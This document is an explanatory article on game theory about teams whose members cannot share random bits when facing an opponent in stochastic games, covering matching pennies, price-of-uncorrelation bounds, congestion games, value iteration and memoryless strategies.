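# Teams that cannot share random bits in stochastic games against an opponent

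## What does it mean for a team to lack shared randomness?

In game theory, a team is a group of players who want the same outcome and face an opponent who wants to prevent it. When everyone moves at the same time, the team usually has to randomise, because an opponent who can foresee its moves can counter them. With shared randomness, all members see the same random source, which the opponent does not see, so the team can act as a single player. With individual randomness, each member has a private source that neither the opponent nor the other members can see, so the team cannot carry out some joint plans. Models of coalitions commonly assume a shared source, but robots, sensors and programs that work apart often have none.

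### Team matching pennies

*Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) starts from a variant of matching pennies. Two team members, Ada and Bertrand, and an opponent simultaneously say "heads" or "tails". The team wins if all three say the same thing, and otherwise the opponent wins. Ada and Bertrand may agree on a plan beforehand, but during play neither sees the result of the other's coin flip.

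Suppose Ada and Bertrand plan to both say heads. An opponent who knows the plan says tails, and the team loses every time. Both players have to be unpredictable, because if only Ada randomises and Bertrand always says heads, the opponent still says tails and Bertrand never matches.

So let Ada say heads with probability p and Bertrand with probability q, each using a private coin. If the opponent says heads, the team wins with probability pq. If the opponent says tails, it wins with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). An opponent who knows p and q picks whichever is worse for the team, which leaves a guarantee of

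min{ pq, (1 − p)(1 − q) }.

Fair coins, p = q = 1/2, make this 1/4, which is the largest possible value. The product of the two quantities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so they cannot both exceed 1/4.

If Ada and Bertrand can both see a coin that the opponent cannot, they can both say whatever it shows. They then both say heads half the time and both say tails the other half, so the team wins with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does. The team cannot guarantee more than this, because the probabilities of "both heads" and "both tails" add up to at most 1. One of them is therefore at most 1/2, and the opponent can choose so that the team wins only on that outcome. With private coins, the team's chance of winning is half as large, because Ada and Bertrand contradict each other half the time and then lose whatever the opponent chose. The reduction can be greater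 for larger teams.

The difference lies in which distributions over joint actions the team can produce. Individual randomness allows only product distributions, in which the probability of a joint action is the members' separate probabilities multiplied together. In the pennies game every product distribution satisfies

P(heads, heads) × P(tails, tails) = P(heads, tails) × P(tails, heads),

since both sides equal p(1 − p)q(1 − q). The shared coin gives 1/4 on the left and 0 on the right, so no choice of p and q can imitate it. The equation also leaves the team with an awkward choice. To rule out disagreement, Ada and Bertrand must make the right side zero, and then either "both heads" or "both tails" has probability zero too. The only way never to clash is to be predictable.

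For a team with private coins, it matters which side commits to its strategy first. The minimax theorem makes the order irrelevant in finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it relies on players being free to mix their options. The team cannot mix freely, because "always both heads" and "always both tails" are each product distributions but a fifty-fifty mixture of them is not. If the opponent commits first, Ada and Bertrand can both name the side the opponent favours and win with probability at least 1/2. The opponent can hold them to exactly 1/2 by tossing a fair coin. The min-max value, the lowest result to which the opponent can hold the team when the opponent commits first, is therefore 1/2. The max-min value, the most the team can guarantee when it commits first, is 1/4. With a shared coin, both are 1/2.

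### Teams that have no common coin

*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives two plausible illustrations, neither of them a documented failure. In the first, a network partition cuts sensors off from each other, so each still has its own random number generator but they can no longer coordinate what they draw. In the second, engineers program the components of a system together and then ship them to different places. Both fit the usual architecture for planning with several agents, in which a planner who knows the whole model designs one controller per agent offline, and each agent then runs its own controller with its own random source.

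A team has shared randomness if its engineers load the same list of secret random numbers into every component before shipping. It lacks shared randomness when nobody has done this, when the list runs out, or when the opponent obtains the list. A common seed written into the software is useless against an opponent who has read the software. Brice and colleagues give a short argument for this in *Dicey Games*. Suppose the opponent can see a random source that the members share. Some outcome of that source is best for the team against an opponent who has seen it. The members could always act as if that outcome had come up, and they would do at least as well without the source.

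Designers sometimes withhold a common source of randomness on purpose. The same paper cites secret-sharing systems, where unrestricted common randomness can weaken privacy, and the unintended communication channels that common randomness can open. Firms may also face legal limits on randomising together, which help prevent collusion.

### The game model

Matching pennies ends after one round, but the general model, the concurrent stochastic game, can go on forever. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a finite set of actions for each player. In every round, all players, including the opponent, choose an action simultaneously. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and everyone's actions. The players see the new state and choose again. A play is the infinite sequence of states that results.

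Team matching pennies is a game of this kind with three states: "start", "won" and "lost". From "start", the game moves to "won" if all three calls match and to "lost" otherwise. It then stays in that state forever.

A strategy for one player is a function. Its input is the history, meaning the sequence of states so far, which everyone can see. Its output is a probability distribution over that player's own actions. A memoryless strategy ignores everything in the history except the current state. A team strategy consists of one strategy per member, and at a history h it gives the joint action (a₁, …, aₙ) the probability

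σ(h)(a₁, …, aₙ) = σ₁(h)(a₁) × … × σₙ(h)(aₙ).

Brice and colleagues in *Limit-sure Winning* call this product form the defining feature of the setting. A team that can use any joint distribution has shared randomness, and the game becomes a two-player game in which the team is a single player whose actions are the joint actions. For a team of ten members with two actions each, the distribution over joint actions at a given history has only ten free parameters without shared randomness, compared with 1,023 with it.

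The game's transitions may involve chance, and all the members see the resulting states. The opponent sees them too, so they don't give the team a secret source of shared randomness. Members can use the history to coordinate, for instance by switching to a new plan when a certain state appears, but at each history the opponent knows every member's probabilities and the members' draws are independent.

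### Who commits first

The team agrees on its whole strategy before play begins. The opponent knows that strategy, down to the last probability, and chooses a response. What the opponent does not know is how the members' random draws will fall in the current round. In Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, the stated reason for this order is "the burden of pessimism": a guarantee should hold against every possible environment, including one that happens to be the worst possible match for the team's design. Formally, the value of the game is

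sup over team strategies of inf over opponent strategies of P(the team meets its objective).

The "sup" is a least upper bound, so the team can get arbitrarily close to the value but may have no strategy that attains it.

Ada and Bertrand may agree on the numbers p and q beforehand, but this does not give them a secret. They cannot also toss a coin together and hide the result from the opponent, because that would be shared randomness drawn before the game.

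The opponent, by contrast, needs no randomness. Once the team has fixed its strategy, the opponent faces a Markov decision process, a problem with a single decision-maker and known probabilities. Randomising between two actions averages their results, which is never better than taking the better action. In the pennies game, the opponent compares pq with (1 − p)(1 − q) to decide which side to name.

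Theorists can replace several opponents with a single opponent who picks an action for each. The merged opponent can correlate those actions in ways that separate opponents cannot, but the proof in *Limit-sure Winning* shows that it gains nothing by doing so. Any randomised strategy of the merged opponent can make all its random draws before the game starts, one for every possible history. A play passes through each history at most once, so drawing early changes no probabilities. The strategy is then an average over deterministic plans, and at least one of those plans must hold the team to a result no higher than the average. Separate opponents can carry out that plan without shared random bits, because each just plays its own part.

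The same reasoning does nothing for the team. It commits first, so the opponent would know its deterministic plan.

### What counts as winning

A reachability objective requires the play to arrive at a target state at some time, as when two robots must get a parcel through a door. A safety objective requires the play to stay within a set of safe states forever, as when a network must never lose contact with its base. When the team has one of these objectives, the opponent has the other. For example, if the team tries to reach a target, the opponent tries to keep the play outside it forever.

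For either objective there are several standards of success. The strictest is sure winning, where every play that can occur under the team's strategy meets the objective, whatever the opponent does. Almost-sure winning requires one team strategy that meets the objective with probability 1 against every opponent strategy. Suppose a single player repeats ordinary two-player matching pennies until the first match, tossing a fair coin each time. The chance of no match in n rounds is 1/2ⁿ, so a match comes with probability 1 and the player wins almost surely. The player does not win surely, because an endless run of mismatches is still a possible play.

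Limit-sure winning is weaker still. For every error λ above zero, the team must have a strategy that succeeds with probability greater than 1 − λ against every response. The strategy may depend on λ, and there may be no strategy that succeeds with probability 1. This can happen when the team has to take a small risk of losing to make progress. Taking a smaller risk improves its chance of winning, but if it takes no risk, it never makes progress. The team can win limit-surely exactly when its value is 1.

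In most games the team cannot do this well, so the natural question is whether it can guarantee success with probability more than a given threshold t (the strict threshold problem) or at least t (the non-strict version). In team matching pennies with private coins, at t = 1/4, the answer is no for the strict version and yes for the non-strict version. The strict answer depends only on the value of the game, while the non-strict answer can also depend on whether some strategy attains that value.

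### How to measure the difficulty of a game

Deciding whether the team can win a game may take a great deal of computation, even with the game's full description. Complexity theorists sort such yes-or-no problems into classes. P contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in time polynomial in the length of the input. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

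A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula in a certain simple form. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, but nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that the question is still far out of reach, even after the proof of its algebraic analogue in November 2026.

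A stronger conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. It is false, as Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). That changes little in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the refutation is still an exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory.

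PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Between NP and PSPACE lies ∃R, the existential theory of the reals. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, define it as the class of problems that reduce in polynomial time to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Team games lead there quite directly. Whether Ada and Bertrand can win with probability greater than t is the question whether there are real numbers p and q between 0 and 1 with

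pq > t and (1 − p)(1 − q) > t.

The product rule multiplies the unknowns together. With a shared coin, the unknowns are the probabilities x of "both heads" and y of "both tails", and the conditions x > t, y > t and x + y ≤ 1 are all linear.

Problems in ∃R are not obviously in NP, because a real solution may be irrational or have too many digits to serve as a short certificate. Schaefer and colleagues note that NP and ∃R could still be equal, though researchers usually think this unlikely. Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, has since improved on the PSPACE bound by placing ∃R in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE based on counting solutions.

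The square-root-sum problem asks whether √a₁ + … + √aₙ is at least k, for given positive integers. It involves no search, but the comparison may need very high precision. Two sums can nearly coincide. For example, √10 + √11 exceeds √5 + √18 by about 0.0002. With more and larger integers the gaps can shrink further, and nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough. Many researchers believe that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, according to Schaefer and colleagues, but *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (2026) describes finding one as a longstanding open problem. Theorists use square-root-sum to judge how hard other problems are. If it reduces to a question about games, then a fast algorithm for the games would also solve square-root-sum, which theorists have been unable to do since 1976.

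## How much can a team lose in a single round?

In team matching pennies, a plan makes Ada and Bertrand both say heads with probability u and both say tails with probability v. The opponent can hold the team's chance of winning to the smaller of the two, so the plan guarantees min{u, v}. How much the team loses without shared randomness depends on which pairs (u, v) it can still achieve.

### The shape of what a team can reach

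With shared randomness, the team members can say heads together with probability u and tails together with probability v, for any u and v with u + v ≤ 1. They contradict each other the rest of the time.

With private coins, u = pq and v = (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are again the members' chances of saying heads. The square root of a product of two non-negative numbers is never more than their average, which gives

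√u ≤ (p + q)/2 and √v ≤ ((1 − p) + (1 − q))/2.

The right-hand sides add up to 1, so every plan with private coins satisfies √u + √v ≤ 1.

The team can also reach every pair that satisfies this condition. It needs pq = u and p + q = 1 + u − v, which makes p and q the two roots of

x² − (1 + u − v)x + u = 0.

The roots are real if 1 + u − v ≥ 2√u, which rearranges to (1 − √u)² ≥ v, the same condition as before. Both roots lie between 0 and 1 because the quadratic equals u ≥ 0 at 0 and v ≥ 0 at 1, and its minimum is between these points.

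On a graph with u and v as axes, shared randomness gives a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Private coins give a region with the same corners, but its boundary between (1, 0) and (0, 1) curves towards the origin. This boundary passes through (1/4, 1/4), while the triangle's edge passes through (1/2, 1/2), and the region has a third of the triangle's area.

Hedging without shared randomness is especially harmful when the team's play is close to deterministic. Suppose the team always says heads and wants to add a 1% chance of "both tails". With shared randomness, the chance of "both heads" falls from 100% to 99%. With private coins, each member has to say tails 10% of the time, so the chance of "both heads" falls to 81%.

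A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The triangle is convex. The region for private coins is not convex because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their average (1/2, 1/2), where √u + √v is about 1.41.

### Why the minimax theorem fails

The same geometry explains why the max-min value (1/4) is lower than the min-max value (1/2).

Suppose the opponent commits first and says heads with probability h. The team then wins with probability hu + (1 − h)v. This is linear in u and v, so it is largest at a corner of the triangle, and the team can reach every corner with private coins. The team therefore wins with probability max(h, 1 − h), with or without shared randomness.

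When the team commits first, it needs a single pair in which u and v are both large, but the boundary of the set of reachable pairs curves inward there. The usual proof of the minimax theorem fails because it requires this set to be convex. Suppose a team cannot guarantee more than c. Then it cannot reach any pair in which u and v both exceed c. If the set is convex, a straight line separates it from the region of such pairs, and the slope of the line gives the opponent a mixed strategy that holds the team to c.

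With private coins and c = 1/4, the two regions still do not meet, but no straight line separates them. Any line with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on one side also has (1/2, 1/2) on that side, and u and v both exceed 1/4 at that point. So the opponent has no mixed strategy that holds the team to 1/4.

The same reasoning applies to any one-round game between a team and a single opponent. The min-max value equals what the team could guarantee with shared randomness, so without it the team loses exactly the difference between the min-max and max-min values.

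### Why the loss needs an opponent who responds

If a machine replaces the opponent and says heads 60% of the time, whatever the team plans, Ada and Bertrand should both always say heads. They then win with probability 0.6, and no coin, private or shared, can raise that probability.

The reason is the same as for the opponent, who needs no randomness once the team has committed. An average over actions is never better than the best action. If Ada switches to her best action and Bertrand then does the same, their new plan is deterministic and at least as good as the original. Likewise, an average over the outcomes of a shared random source is never better than the best outcome.

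Control theorists have proved versions of this for teams whose members have different information. Meshram (2021), in *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games*, showed that in one-shot problems, private or common randomness that is independent of the environment does not lower the team's expected cost. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, found that the set of distributions a team can produce is generally not convex, but that deterministic plans are still optimal. The two findings are consistent because, as *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* (2022) argues, the expected cost is linear and shared randomness adds only averages of plans the team already had.

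The same holds for longer problems. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves it for teams that act repeatedly on partial observations by treating each complete plan as one action in a one-shot game, where the same argument applies. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, consider teams such as drones monitoring traffic, where a second look at the same road is worth less than the first. Members of these teams can still achieve the best possible reward when they draw their actions independently.

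Meshram's result covers only randomness that carries no information. An adviser who has seen the members' observations can help by sending everyone a common signal, because the members learn something about the environment from it. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) point out in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that randomising can also help an agent with too little memory, which might otherwise repeat a harmful loop because it has forgotten being there.

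Neither qualification applies to the pennies game. Shared randomness helps the team there only because the opponent chooses a response to the team's plan. Against a fixed opponent, the best deterministic plan does as well as any randomized one, so engineers who test a team against a fixed simulated opponent will never see the loss.

### The worst case as a ratio

*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) defines the price of uncorrelation as what a team can guarantee with shared randomness divided by what it can guarantee without it. When a team of k members with m actions each faces one opponent and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this ratio is at most mᵏ⁻¹, and some games reach that bound.

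The team loses the most in larger versions of matching pennies. Each team member and the opponent pick one of m actions, and the team gets 1 if all the choices match and 0 otherwise. With shared randomness, the members can all play the same uniformly random action, which guarantees an expected payoff of 1/m.

With private randomness, the probability that all the members pick a particular action is the product of k separate probabilities. The k-th root of that product is at most the average of the k probabilities. These averages add up to 1 over all m actions, so some action has an average of at most 1/m and therefore a product of at most 1/mᵏ. The opponent picks that action. Uniform play achieves 1/mᵏ, so the ratio is mᵏ⁻¹.

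With two actions and three members, the team's guarantee falls to 1/8, as Brice and colleagues also calculate, while shared randomness would give 1/2. With ten actions and five members, the guarantee is 1/100,000 without shared randomness and 1/10 with it.

No game is worse than this, because a team can always keep part of the best shared plan's payoff without sharing random bits. One member plays each action as often as the plan prescribes, and every other member picks uniformly among the actions that the plan ever assigns to that member. If the plan gives a joint action probability P, the first member plays the right part with probability at least P, and each of the others does so with probability at least 1/m. The joint action therefore comes up with probability at least P/mᵏ⁻¹. Other combinations will also come up by accident, but payoffs are never negative, so the team still expects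 at least 1/mᵏ⁻¹ of the plan's payoff.

Basilico and colleagues note that the number of actions the plan actually uses can replace m in this bound. The best shared plan solves a linear program, so if the opponent has d actions, some best plan uses at most d joint actions. The loss is then at most a factor of dᵏ⁻¹, even if each member has thousands of actions.

The ratio depends on where the payoff scale has its zero, so adding a constant to every payoff changes it. Basilico and colleagues correctly remark that any game can be rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, but the ratio changes if the rescaling adds a constant. If Ada and Bertrand receive 2 for a win and 1 for a loss, their guarantees are 1.5 with a shared coin and 1.25 without. The ratio is then 1.2 instead of 2, although the game is the same. The ratio is easy to interpret when the payoffs are winning probabilities, because zero then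 has a natural meaning. For other payoffs, the difference between the guarantees is a safer measure.

### The worst case as a difference

Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, scale payoffs to lie between −1 and 1. If a team could guarantee V with shared randomness, then without it the team loses at most

(1 + V)(1 − 1/mᵏ⁻¹).

This is the ratio bound in different units. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a winning probability of W corresponds to V = 2W − 1. The formula then reduces to a guarantee that a team with private coins can win with probability at least W/mᵏ⁻¹. In team matching pennies, this limits the loss in winning probability to 1/4, and the team loses exactly that much.

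Schulman and Vazirani show that no general bound holds if each member copies the frequencies of the shared plan, playing every action as often as before but independently of the others. Suppose that, against one of the opponent's actions, a team of two wins only if both members play a certain rare action, and that the shared plan has them play it together 1% of the time. If each member instead plays it independently 1% of the time, they play it together only 0.01% of the time, a hundred times less often.

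The remedy is to play rare actions more often. For k members with two actions each, *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) replaces a frequency x of at most 1/2 with (2x)^(1/k)/2. In the example, 1% becomes about 7%, and both members take the rare action together 0.5% of the time. They lose a factor of two, the most that the general bound allows for two members with two actions each.

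Schulman and Vazirani mainly study games in which both sides are teams without shared randomness. Each side loses something by committing first, and the difference between committing first and committing second is the sum of the two losses. This difference can be almost as large as the full range of payoffs.

In one example, each side has k members, and each member says heads or tails. If both sides are unanimous, they play ordinary matching pennies. If only one side is unanimous, it wins, and if neither is, the game is a tie. When the members of each side share random bits, the game is even. When they have only private coins, the side that commits to a strategy second can see which unanimous call its rivals are less likely to make, and can make the unanimous call that loses only to that one. The rivals make that call with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, so with ten members a side, the side that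 commits second wins more than 99.9% of the time.

Much of the loss is unavoidable once two team members have committed to their probabilities. Whatever probabilities they choose, there is a call that both make at most a quarter of the time. The opponent can play so that the team wins only if both make that call. The opponent then wins at least three quarters of the time, even if the rest of the team chooses last.

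### Games in which the team loses little or nothing

A team loses the most in games where the whole team fails if one member doesn't coordinate with the others. Basilico and colleagues also measured the ratio in games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, using 100 games of each size and teams of two to four members. With two members, the average ratio approached about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, and with four members it stayed close to 1. If anything, these figures are too high, because they compare the shared plan with the best private plan a solver found, which may not be the best possible.

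However, random games are unlikely to show a large loss. If the payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a team with many actions gets close to 1/2 by playing uniformly at random, so the ratio can hardly go above 2. In a matching game, almost every joint action has a payoff of 0, so playing this way earns the team little. The average loss was therefore small partly because of how Basilico and colleagues generated the games. In one of their more structured classes, which models price competition between firms, the loss seemed to grow with the number of actions.

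Traffic networks are a better-understood case. In *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, Orzech and Rinard (2023) study a team whose members each choose a route between the same start and destination. Interceptors, who can coordinate freely and so amount to a single opponent, choose road segments and add a surcharge to each. The team tries to keep its total cost low, which counts each segment only once even if several members use it.

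In one example, a team of five chooses among ten separate roads that cost 1 each, and meeting the one interceptor adds a surcharge of 10. With shared randomness, the members all take the same randomly chosen road. The road costs the team 1, and they meet the interceptor a tenth of the time, so the expected cost is 2. With private randomness, the best plan is for each member to pick a road at random. They use about 4.1 different roads on average, and the expected cost is about 8.2.

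The ratio in this example is 4.1, while the general bound for five members with ten actions is 10,000. For m separate roads of equal length and k members, the ratio under uniform play is m(1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ), which never exceeds the smaller of m and k. Orzech and Rinard prove that in every network in their model, the ratio is at most the number of members and at most the size of the minimum cut (the smallest number of road segments whose closure would separate the start from the destination). Both limits also hold if the team cares only about when its slowest member arrives. In the example, the team's cost is then about 5.1 with private randomness and 2 with shared randomness.

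Orzech and Rinard say the loss is smaller because interceptors can delay traffic but cannot stop it. A team that fails to coordinate uses more roads than it needs to, but everyone still arrives, whereas in matching pennies such a team gets nothing.

The loss also depends on the size of the surcharge. If the surcharge is 1 instead of 10, the members do best by all taking the same fixed road. The interceptor is certain to catch them, but they pay only 2, compared with 1.1 under shared randomness. As the surcharge shrinks towards zero, so does the loss.

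If every route crosses the same bridge, the minimum cut is 1 and the team loses nothing by lacking shared randomness. The interceptor waits at the bridge, which the members would have to cross even if they could share random bits.

A team loses nothing when one of its best shared plans is already a product distribution. Basilico and colleagues give the simplest kind of example, a game in which two members have a fixed pair of actions that wins whatever the opponent does. The pennies game also works this way if we change the rules so that the team wins when at least one member matches the opponent. Ada can then always say heads and Bertrand always tails, and they win every time without tossing a coin.

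Meshram's result for games between two teams covers such cases. If the game has a saddle point, meaning a pair of deterministic plans where neither team gains by changing only its own plan, then randomness independent of the environment helps neither team.

A team may also need to randomise without needing to share its randomness. If only Ada has to match the opponent, whatever Bertrand calls, she can guarantee the team 1/2 by flipping a private coin.

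## What changes when the game lasts many rounds?

In team matching pennies, one failure to match ends the game. In longer games, a team can often try again. In *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, Brice and colleagues use a game about a sliding door to test whether these extra tries make up for the lack of a shared coin.

### The sliding door

Two robots have to push an object through a doorway. In every round the opponent slides the door so that either the left or the right side is open, and at the same moment each robot pushes the object left or right. If both push towards the open side, the object goes through and the team wins. If both push towards the closed side, nothing happens and they play another round. If they push in different directions, the object breaks and the team loses.

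With a shared coin, the robots can always push the same way, so the object never breaks. The object goes through with probability 1/2 in each round, whatever the opponent does. The chance that they are still pushing after ten rounds is below 0.1%, and they win almost surely.

Now suppose the robots use private coins and push left with probabilities p and q, while the door is always open on the left. In each round they win with probability pq and play again with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Their chance of eventually winning is the chance of winning in a round divided by the chance that the round ends the game:

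pq / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)) = pq / (p + q − pq).

If the door is always open on the right, the chance is

(1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

With fair coins both chances are 1/4 divided by 3/4, which is 1/3. No other p and q make both larger. To see this, turn the two fractions upside down, which gives 1/p + 1/q − 1 and 1/(1 − p) + 1/(1 − q) − 1. If both chances were above 1/3, both of these expressions would be below 3, so 1/p, 1/q, 1/(1 − p) and 1/(1 − q) would add up to less than 8. But 1/p + 1/(1 − p) equals 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4 because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. The same holds for q, so the sum is at least 8. (If p or q is 0 or 1, the opponent can keep one side open for ever and the team never wins.)

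If the robots flip fair coins, the opponent gains nothing by moving the door between rounds, because the robots' chances in each round are the same whichever side the door is on. The guarantee is therefore 1/3, the figure Brice and colleagues give.

If the opponent had to commit first, both robots could push towards whichever side was more likely to be open. They would never break the object and would win with probability 1. Without a shared coin, the team's guarantee thus falls from 1 to 1/3, compared with a fall from 1/2 to 1/4 in the pennies game. Retries help the team with or without a shared coin, but they help much more with one.

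### Why retries help only so far

With fair private coins, the robots win a quarter of the rounds and break the object in half of them. Retrying does not change these odds. If a team wins each round with probability s and fails irreversibly with probability f, its chance of eventually winning is s/(s + f). A shared coin helps because it reduces f to zero.

If a sturdier object broke only with probability d when the robots disagreed, fair private coins would guarantee a winning probability of 1/(1 + 2d). A 1% risk of breaking gives the team a 98% chance of winning. If the object never breaks, the robots win almost surely, and the only disadvantage of private coins is that winning takes four rounds on average instead of two. Designers who cannot give a team shared randomness may therefore be able to make its failures reversible instead.

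The robots cannot solve the problem by becoming more predictable. If each pushes left 90% of the time, they disagree in only 18% of rounds instead of 50%. But when the door is open on the right, they win only 1% of rounds, and their chance of eventually winning falls to about 5%. In other games, such as the guarded door in Brice and colleagues' *Limit-sure Winning*, a team can make failure as rare as it likes compared with success.

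### Value iteration

So far the robots have used the same p and q in every round. To find out whether they could gain by changing them over time, we can work backwards from the target.

Give every state t a number v(t) between 0 and 1, as an estimate of the team's chance of winning from there. Now imagine that the team plays a single round from a state s and receives v(t) if the next state is t. The one-step operator, written Pre, gives the most that the team can guarantee in this one-round game:

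Pre(v)(s) = max over product distributions of min over opponent actions of the expected v(t).

Value iteration starts from v₀, which is 1 at the target states and 0 everywhere else, and applies the operator repeatedly, so that vₙ₊₁ = Pre(vₙ). The number vₙ(s) is the best probability the team can guarantee of reaching a target from s within n rounds.

At the sliding door, only the starting state's number changes. Call it x. Fair coins guarantee (1 + x)/4, because the robots win with probability 1/4 and return to the start with probability 1/4. Always pushing left guarantees x, because the opponent can keep the left side closed. No other p and q beat the better of these two options, and fair coins are better as long as x is below 1/3. Value iteration therefore gives

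0, 1/4, 5/16, 21/64, 85/256, …

The number after n steps is (1 − 1/4ⁿ)/3, which approaches 1/3.

Brice and colleagues prove that value iteration converges to the max-min value in every game of this kind, though it can take very many steps. The values it computes never fall and never exceed 1, so they have a limit. The rest of the proof shows, in two parts, that this limit is the max-min value.

The first half shows that the team can get as close to w as it likes. The team guarantees vₙ by choosing a large n and playing the best distribution for n remaining rounds, then the best one for n − 1, and so on.

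The second half shows that the team cannot guarantee more than w, even if it remembers the whole history. For each n, the opponent has a response that keeps the chance of success within n rounds at or below vₙ. The published proof then assumes that a single response works for every n. This does not follow automatically, but the gap is easy to close. The operator is continuous, so Pre(w) = w. Therefore, after any history and for any distribution the team uses, the opponent has an action that does not raise the expected value of w. If the opponent always picks such an action, the expected value of w never exceeds its starting value. Since w is 1 at the target, the chance of having reached the target never exceeds that starting value either.

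The robots therefore cannot beat 1/3 by changing their probabilities from round to round.

Value iteration starts from zero so that it reaches the smallest solution of x = Pre(x), which is the true value. At the sliding door, every x between 1/3 and 1 is a solution, because the robots can push against a closed door forever and keep returning to a state with the same x.

### Why the team needs no memory

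The strategy in the first half of that proof depends on how many rounds remain, so each team member has to keep count. Brice and colleagues show that counting is unnecessary, because if some team strategy reaches the target with probability greater than t against every opponent strategy, then some memoryless team strategy does too.

The robots need a memoryless strategy that preserves the value and also makes progress. If they find the limit w and play, in each state, a distribution that achieves Pre(w), they may not make progress. At the sliding door, for example, w is 1/3, and always pushing left achieves Pre(w) because the worst that can happen is a return to a state worth 1/3. But the robots can then end up pushing against a closed door forever.

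Brice and colleagues therefore use an earlier step of value iteration. They choose n large enough for vₙ to exceed t at the starting state. Each state's level is the first step k at which its vₖ equals its vₙ. A target state has level 0. At any other state with a positive vₙ, the members always play a distribution that was best at step k, where k is the state's level and the next states are valued by vₖ₋₁.

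The choice of distribution ensures that the expected value of vₖ₋₁ at the next state is at least vₙ at the current one. The numbers never fall from one step of value iteration to the next, so the same bound holds for the expected value of vₙ at the next state. This means that vₙ never falls on average during play. Since vₙ is also bounded, it converges with probability 1 by the martingale convergence theorem. With finitely many states, vₙ has only finitely many possible values, so it eventually stays at one of them.

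With probability 1, the play does not get stuck at a positive number c without reaching the target. When vₙ equals c at the current state and some possible next state has a different number, the play moves to such a state with at least a certain minimum probability, since there are finitely many states and actions. If all the possible next states also have the number c, then vₖ₋₁ must already have been c at each of them, or the average of vₖ₋₁ over them would be too low. They therefore all have lower levels than the current state. Levels cannot keep falling forever, so while the play stays at c, it repeatedly reaches states where it has at least that minimum probability of moving to a different number, and eventually it does.

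The play therefore reaches either the target, where vₙ is 1, or states where vₙ is 0. The average final value of vₙ is thus the chance of reaching the target. This chance is at least the starting value of vₙ, which is greater than t.

In the sliding door example, this construction rules out always pushing left, because at step n that choice guarantees only vₙ₋₁, while tossing fair coins guarantees vₙ, which is larger. So the robots toss fair coins in every round.

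The corresponding result for a single player against an opponent is much older. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) recounts that memoryless strategies get arbitrarily close to the value in that case, even with countably many states, as long as the players have finitely many actions. Brice and colleagues adapted a two-player proof that relied on the max-min and min-max values being equal. Their proof doesn't need this equality because the opponent always responds to probabilities the team has already fixed.

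The theorem does not cover a team that can guarantee exactly t and no more. In finite two-player games, a player in that position needs no memory. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* also reports a proof by Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux that a player with an optimal strategy for reaching the target in such a game has a memoryless optimal strategy.

For engineers, the theorem means that a controller can be a table with one probability for each state and action. It doesn't need a clock or a record of past states.

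### Why public history is not a secret coin

The opponent sees every state that the team sees, so chance events during the game do not give the team secret random bits. If Ada and Bertrand let a randomly coloured light decide their calls, the opponent would see the light too and win every time by saying the opposite.

This reasoning depends on what the members remember. In the model of Brice and colleagues, a member's strategy can depend on past states but not on that member's own past actions. This restriction can lower the team's guarantee. Suppose Ada and Bertrand first play a practice round, after which everyone learns only whether their two calls matched. If each remembers their own call, each can work out the other's, but the opponent cannot work out either. Ada and Bertrand can therefore choose their practice calls by tossing private coins and then both repeat Ada's call, which raises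 their guarantee from 1/4 to 1/2. A robot that logs its own actions may therefore do better than the theorem suggests.

*Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) studies how much a team can gain in this way, extending earlier work by Gossner and Tomala. The same one-round game repeats many times, and the team wants a high average payoff. Team members see each other's past actions, but the opponent sees only a noisy version.

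The team begins with a block of rounds in which each member randomises privately. The members then apply an agreed function to the record of their actions. They choose the function so that its output looks almost random to an opponent who has seen only a noisy version of the record. The members use this output as secret shared bits to coordinate in the next block, and their actions in that block supply the bits for the block after it.

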